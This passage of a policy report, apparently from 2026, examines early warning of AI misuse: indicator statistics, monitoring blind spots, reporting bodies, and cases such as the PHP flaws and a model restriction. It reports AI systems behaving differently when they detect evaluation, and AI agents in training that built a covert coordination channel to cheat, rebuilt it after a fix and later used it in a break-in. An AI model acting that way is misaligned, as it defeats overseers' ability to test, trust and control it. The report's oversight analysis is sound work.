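A second indicator of the same quality helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both indicators will flag the same 12.8 or so dangerous groups (64% of 20) and 9.8 harmless ones (1% of 980), so a group flagged by both has about a 57% chance of being a real threat. With three indicators, the chance is about 91%. But requiring more alarms means missing more of the real threats. One indicator misses 20% of them, a rule that requires two alarms misses 36%, and a rule that requires three misses almost half.

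The gain shrinks quickly if one mistake can set off both alarms. Suppose the second indicator still flags 90% of the dangerous groups that the first flags, but also flags half of the first's false alarms instead of a tenth. Both indicators then flag 14.4 dangerous groups and 49 harmless ones, so a group flagged by both has only a 23% chance of being a real threat. If the second indicator always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 14%, and adding more such indicators doesn't raise it.

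Many AI indicators are correlated in this way. Two benchmark scores may rise together because a model has learned both sets of answers. Five news stories about a new kind of attack may all repeat one company's report. A test result and a forensic report from a victim's network are less likely to be wrong for the same reason, since no obvious mistake would affect both. This is a good reason to collect indicators from all three of Horne's spaces instead of adding more benchmarks.

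The result also depends on the assumed starting figure of 2%, and nobody knows the true figure for AI misuse. If only two groups in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance that a flagged group was dangerous would be less than 2% after one alarm and about 11% after two independent alarms. Warnings about the rarest and worst attacks will therefore usually be weak, even when the indicators are good. A weak warning can still justify a small response. A 14% chance is enough to justify phoning the company that sold the equipment, but not arresting the customer.

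### When no alarm goes off

If a good indicator has not flagged a group, that group is less likely to be dangerous. In the example above, the absence of a flag from the first indicator lowers the chance from 2% to about 0.5%. But if the indicator could not have detected the group's preparations, the chance stays at about 2%. This can happen in at least four places.

The most obvious thing to monitor is the private use of open-weight models. Download counts don't help much, because they don't distinguish a handful of attackers from other users. Evidence comes mainly from seized computers and victims' networks, and it arrives late. The safest assumption for planning is that attackers with suitable hardware have a model's abilities from the day its weights are released.

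Secret state programmes are harder to monitor. Chips, data centres and the movements of researchers indicate how much a state is investing, but not how capable its best model is or what the model is for. Rosen and Covino put China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the American frontier, but the true gap would be smaller if China had a better model that it kept secret.

American and British officials may also know too little about models in their own countries. Rosen and Covino note that companies often use their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. Government testing of these models is voluntary and uneven, and the agreements seem to cover only models that companies plan to release. If so, the ability indicator will change when a company decides to release a model, which may be long after the company, or a thief, could first have used it. Rosen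 and Covino propose that CAISI negotiate agreements to test internal models as well.

The fourth blind spot is that tests can be unreliable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list evidence that AI systems can change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. If this cut an indicator's detection rate from 80% to 40%, the chance of danger when no alarm goes off would be about 1.3%, nearly three times as high as at the 80% rate. Comparing test results with real use is a partial remedy. If AI companies keep catching people using a model for something it supposedly cannot do, the test is probably wrong, and an early-warning system could treat that mismatch as a separate indicator.

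These blind spots overlap. A state with a secret model would probably run it on its own machines, keep it away from outside testers and buy its equipment through intermediaries. Four indicators would then show no sign of the model for the same reason, and an analyst who treated them as independent would be far too reassured.

### The cost of watching users

AI companies' records of their users can give early warning of a particular attack, but collecting and reading them intrudes on a vast number of innocent people. Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious harm, and its automated detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 800 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users would be planning serious harm.

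If staff read the conversations of everyone the detector flagged, they would intrude on 100,000 harmless people. A second automated check could reduce that number. If it kept 90% of the dangerous users and only 1% of the harmless ones, staff would have 720 dangerous and about 1,000 harmless people left to examine. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and software would still have scanned everyone's conversations.

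Monitoring would wrongly flag some users more often than others, especially security researchers, who ask how to exploit flaws, and virologists, who ask about viruses. They are also the people whose work defenders most need. If they expect a company to flag them or pass their names to the police, some will move to open-weight models on their own machines. The NCSC already warns about "shadow AI", where staff move sensitive data to personal devices so that they can use unapproved tools. Strict monitoring could encourage similar workarounds, leaving the company with less to observe.

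The most useful monitoring is also the most intrusive. To catch a fraud like the dating apps, or a user who splits forbidden work into small pieces, a company has to keep records for weeks and link them across accounts. These records would be valuable to a government that wanted to find its critics, and several of the governments in Anthropic's report were using AI for that purpose.

Some kinds of monitoring reveal less about individuals. Companies can share technical traces of attacks, or counts of malicious requests, without sharing conversations. Rosen and Covino propose an exchange through which the major AI and cloud companies would detect and disrupt AI agents that carry out attacks. They also want federal agencies to give their own agents identifiers, so that the agencies can limit and trace what each agent does. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain has committed £40 million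 to a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor uncontrolled AI bots. Watching what agents do on networks is less invasive than reading what people type, though the activity of an agent working for one person can still reveal a lot about that person.

The case for reading conversations is strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic, the attacker is likely to need a hosted model, and a less intrusive signal has already flagged the account. Biological misuse by a novice comes closest to meeting all three conditions, at least while the best open-weight models are less capable than hosted ones or too expensive for a novice to run privately. Fraud meets them less often, and banks can monitor the payments instead. Reading conversations would achieve least against a capable state, because the state can run its own model and the company would then be reading only other people's conversations.

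## Who would receive a warning, and what would make them act?

By late 2026, an AI company with worrying information about one of its models could report it to at least seven bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Five of them rely on companies to report voluntarily. The other two can require reports by law, but mostly about harm that has already happened.

### Where a warning can go

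| Body | What it receives | Compulsory? | How fast | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Models to test | No | Usually before release | Developers without an agreement |
| NSA (US) | Models that may be very good at hacking | No | Up to 30 days before other partners get them | Everything except cyber |
| AISI (UK) | Models to test | No | Usually before release | Developers that decline |
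| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities | No | No public deadline | Companies outside the Forum |
| GOLD EAGLE (US) | Flaws in software | No | No public deadline | What models can do |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | 15 days for most incidents | Most misuse and most thefts |
| The EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, a risk report on each model | Yes | 2 to 15 days for incidents, under the code of practice | Misuse that the developer cannot see |

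CAISI is the main American contact for developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often remove a model's safeguards for these tests, and experts from other agencies can take part. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

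CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and its independence is in doubt. One director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked Burns's ties to Anthropic. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had begun sending informal reports to the White House. This arrangement might get a warning to a powerful official sooner, but it also makes it easier for that official to suppress an unwelcome result.

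The NSA, not CAISI, decides which models have the most dangerous cyber capabilities. President Trump gave it that job on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to designate "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had completed the scheme on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

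The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, check the NSA's work.

AISI also relies on voluntary access but publishes more of what it finds. Even so, it published its Zero Energy result for GPT-6 Astra almost three months after OpenAI released the model. British officials presumably knew the result sooner, but a company deciding how urgently to improve its defences had to wait for publication.

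Companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that all six members had joined a voluntary agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement does not cover xAI or the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information given to the government could become public.

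GOLD EAGLE, which Trump's order also set up, deals with software flaws. The White House (2026) said the Treasury, the Department of War and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, had worked with industry to create it. It began work in mid-July, collecting reports, removing duplicates and deciding which flaws to fix first.

A month later, experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive doubted that it could cope. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said that the group handling its reports had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. According to American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, banks also worry about a conflict between the Treasury's promise to keep their scan results private and away from regulators and GOLD EAGLE's role in sharing findings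 across government. CSIS argues that biology and nuclear security need similar mechanisms.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

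The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Misuse generally counts only if it causes a catastrophe, meaning a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An operation like the 2025 extortion of 17 organisations would probably not qualify.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights; ten for a death; and 15 for other serious harm. If a foreign state stole a signatory's weights, the company would have to tell the AI Office within five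 days, but SB 53 would not require it to tell California unless somebody was hurt.

The most useful European rule for early warning is probably the one requiring companies that sign the code to also give the AI Office a report on the risks of each model by the time they put the model on the market. The office can then learn about a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it.

### Three plans for a central body

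The oldest of the three plans, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), proposes that Congress set up a reporting system for dangerous AI abilities. It borrows from software security, where researchers tell a product's maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Developers would have to report their test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS would sort the reports and pass them on, and other agencies would lead working groups to deal with each kind of threat.

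Rosen and Covino would put the hub under the Director of National Intelligence instead. The director's office would combine secret intelligence about attackers with CAISI's knowledge of models, then send warnings to other agencies and to industry at suitable levels of classification. They also propose a panel of outside experts with security clearance, which would meet whenever an incident passed a set level of severity.

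A former head of CISA made the third proposal in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (August 2026). Every week, technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new abilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what the government should do if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official, who could order more tests or call an emergency response.

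The comparison below is a judgement, since none of the three exists.

| | BIS clearinghouse | Intelligence hub | Weekly council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Could forward a report within hours, but needs an act of Congress first | Fast between agencies, slower to reach industry | Up to a week between meetings, but could start at once |
| Secrecy | Weaker, because many defenders would receive reports | Strong | Strong, if rival companies keep each other's secrets |
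| Expertise | Export controls; would have to hire AI specialists | Foreign attackers, with CAISI for models | Both models and attackers |
| Independence | From companies, but not from the government | From companies, but not from the government | Weak, since companies would help judge their own products |

Of the three, only the BIS plan would force companies to report, and only the council makes a named person responsible for acting. One body could do both, and it would be better than any of them.

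Meserole would rather strengthen the existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating an institution. That is true, but Meserole represents an industry-funded body whose members would have to do the reporting. Meserole also concedes in the same testimony that policymakers have known little about how quickly models' hacking abilities were improving, which suggests that the existing channels were not working well.

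### April: a developer restricts its own model

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview had an unusual advantage because the company could act on it itself. Anthropic knew from its own tests what the model could do, and responded with the restricted release described earlier. It lost sales as a result, and also bore the cost of giving defenders free use of the model.

The government had to create most of its response from scratch. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a stronger order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, raised concerns. The weaker order came eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, GOLD EAGLE about 14 weeks after it and the testing framework nearly 17. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in the same month as the framework,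 so the government was finishing its preparations at about the time anyone could download a model with some of the same abilities.

Meserole argues that nobody should have been surprised, because recent models were following a trend visible for almost two years. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% by then, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. But this evidence is about writing software and finding flaws. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws. Officials could have foreseen the direction of progress and prepared for it, but they would probably have expected more time.

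### June: a public statement and a secret reason

In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would soon be able to overwhelm many organisations' defences. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, as quoted in Regan's CNN report *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*. They advised organisations to fix faulty software, replace old systems, limit access and use AI in their own defence.

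This was sound advice, but it would have been just as sound a year earlier. The agencies did not name a model, a test score or a date that should make an organisation do anything new.

By contrast, the American order against Anthropic, issued shortly before the statement, was a drastic action with little public explanation. CNN describes it as a suspension of foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while The Record says it forced Anthropic to take the models offline. Both could be right if Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration relaxed the order weeks later.

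Nobody outside the government can tell whether the order prevented an attack, but it did cut off legitimate users, including defenders in allied countries whose own intelligence agencies were urging them to use AI. The South China Morning Post suggested that the shutdown could also help a Chinese competitor. A developer can often repair a weakness in a hosted model's safeguards, so a shorter suspension might have done as much good.

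### October: the PHP flaws

The PHP case tested whether people could keep a warning secret until a fix was ready. About 70% of websites run on PHP, and the two flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The times below come mainly from the PHP Foundation's account, which Mynavi News summarised in *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). *PHP2Shell* (2026), by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, gives the August dates.

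| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August | Researchers report the first flaw to PHP; a second team finds the problems independently later that month |
| 17 October | Someone tries to use the flaws against an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP brings the release of its fix forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October |
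| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif, the company that reported the flaws, publishes a video of a working attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases the fix more than six hours early |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the fix; CISA and the NSA issue alerts |

PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years without treating it as urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. AI made the problem urgent because attackers could use a model to help find the flaws, as the researchers at Calif had done. The second team's discovery in August suggested that the flaws would not stay secret.

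Amazon's decoy produced the clearest warning, but TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) suggests that Amazon reported it only after the flaws were public. Nobody knows how the attacker learned of the flaws.

The leak seems to have been an honest mistake. A consultant who posted the reference numbers apologised, explaining that a contact had said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release as a decision made after talking to other researchers. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that such embargoes are not legally binding and work only because the participants want them to.

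They also become less reliable as more people join. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 63% with 100. A clearinghouse for dangerous AI abilities would face the same difficulty, because it would have to tell defenders about an ability before they could prepare for it.

Britain's NCSC advised organisations that could not install the fix to take their systems offline. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took systems offline, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice. About three weeks later, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, and some experts thought the threat was overblown.

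That verdict may have been premature. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks from 30 October onwards that installed backdoors and destructive tools. Suspected Chinese hackers also broke into a network affiliated with the American government, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). By then, more than half of an estimated 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, though other estimates of the number exposed are as low as two million. The warning reached people who needed to act on it, but many of them could not or did not.

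### Why do warnings fail to produce action?

Acting on an uncertain warning is worthwhile if the response costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. In a hypothetical case, an attack would do $1 billion of damage, and a $20 million response would prevent half of it. The response is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 4%, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million.

The people who pay for the response are often not the ones an attack would harm. If an AI company has to pay the $20 million but would bear only $50 million of the damage, the response saves it at most $25 million. On purely commercial grounds, it should wait until an attack is 80% likely. Sharing information also has drawbacks for companies. When the White House asked technology companies about AI and cybersecurity, some hesitated to hand over sensitive information, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

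False alarms make a correct policy look wrong. If one warning in ten is real, acting on all ten costs $200 million and saves $500 million, but officials will see nothing happen after nine of them. Some false alarms come from haste. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* records that during the PHP emergency, the security company Sophos reported a successful break-in, then withdrew the report on 22 October after finding only scanning and failed attempts.

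When the evidence is secret, the people who have to act cannot judge it. A software maker that hears a model has crossed a classified threshold doesn't know which of its products to check first. Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from the outcome. Outsiders have no way to show that the June order was a mistake, if it was one, and the administration gets little of the credit that would help it act again if the order was right.

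Warnings also fail when nobody has agreed what they should lead to. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had a warning weeks before the Hugging Face incident. AI agents in training had used shared infrastructure as a channel to coordinate ways of cheating, and OpenAI found out when this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt the channel, which they later used in the break-in. No rule had required OpenAI to stop and find out why the agents were doing this.

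Some governments have had nobody whose job it was to respond. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) reports that 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats to Australia. They estimated a 40% to 50% chance that within five years AI would give more people access to dangerous capabilities and thereby cause at least moderate harm (more than nine deaths or $20 million in losses). Depending on the threat, 78% to 93% of them rated the government's existing measures inadequate.

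The article used this finding to argue for an Australian AI institute, which the government announced later that year. The experts judged only Australia's measures in 2025, so their verdict does not directly apply to the United States or Britain, which already had testing bodies. But many countries share the gap they described, with separate regulators for medicine and aviation and none for general-purpose AI.

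The former CISA director argues that institutions discount evidence of a danger when acting before it is certain seems costly or alarmist. The examples include the September 2001 attacks, the Challenger disaster and the Fukushima meltdown. The warnings in these cases all came true, so the people who ignored them look worse than they might if the list included the many warnings that came to nothing.

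### The case against automatic triggers

Triggers would deal with some of these failures. They save time, and a company would find them harder to dispute because it accepted the rule before it knew which model would be affected. But a trigger that nobody can override has serious faults.

An automatic trigger may go off for the wrong reason. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) reports that PHP's advance notice, published on the evening of 20 October, said the team might release its fix even sooner if details of a flaw became public or attackers used it. The word "might" left the team free to wait. If the rule had been to publish as soon as anything leaked, PHP would have released the fix on the afternoon of 20 October, when only reference numbers were circulating. Attackers could then have studied the fix before the companies that distribute PHP had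 updates ready for their users.

People can also set off a trigger deliberately. If a rumour were enough to make governments take websites offline, a hostile state could cause that disruption by starting one. Developers, by contrast, have an incentive to avoid setting off a trigger. Under the American framework, they choose whether to ask the government to assess their models, so a developer that expected a damaging automatic response could decide not to ask. Even a compulsory test might understate a model's abilities, because a company that fears the result has less reason to help the testers get the model's best performance.

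A fixed response may also be out of date by the time it is needed. Restricting a hosted model protects defenders only while no similar open-weight model exists. Once one does, the restriction mainly takes a tool away from legitimate users.

These objections make a strong case against automatic shutdowns but only a weak one against automatic preparation. Sending test results to the agencies that need them, warning software makers to have staff ready and calling a meeting within a day all take little effort and do little harm if the alarm is false. Rosen and Covino's expert panel would work this way, since crossing the threshold would bring the experts together without dictating what they recommend. A person needs to decide on more disruptive steps, such as cutting off a model's users, but a rule can set a deadline and require that person to publish reasons, or to give them to a legislative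 committee if the evidence is secret. Under such a rule, a warning could be ignored only if an identifiable person decided not to act on it.
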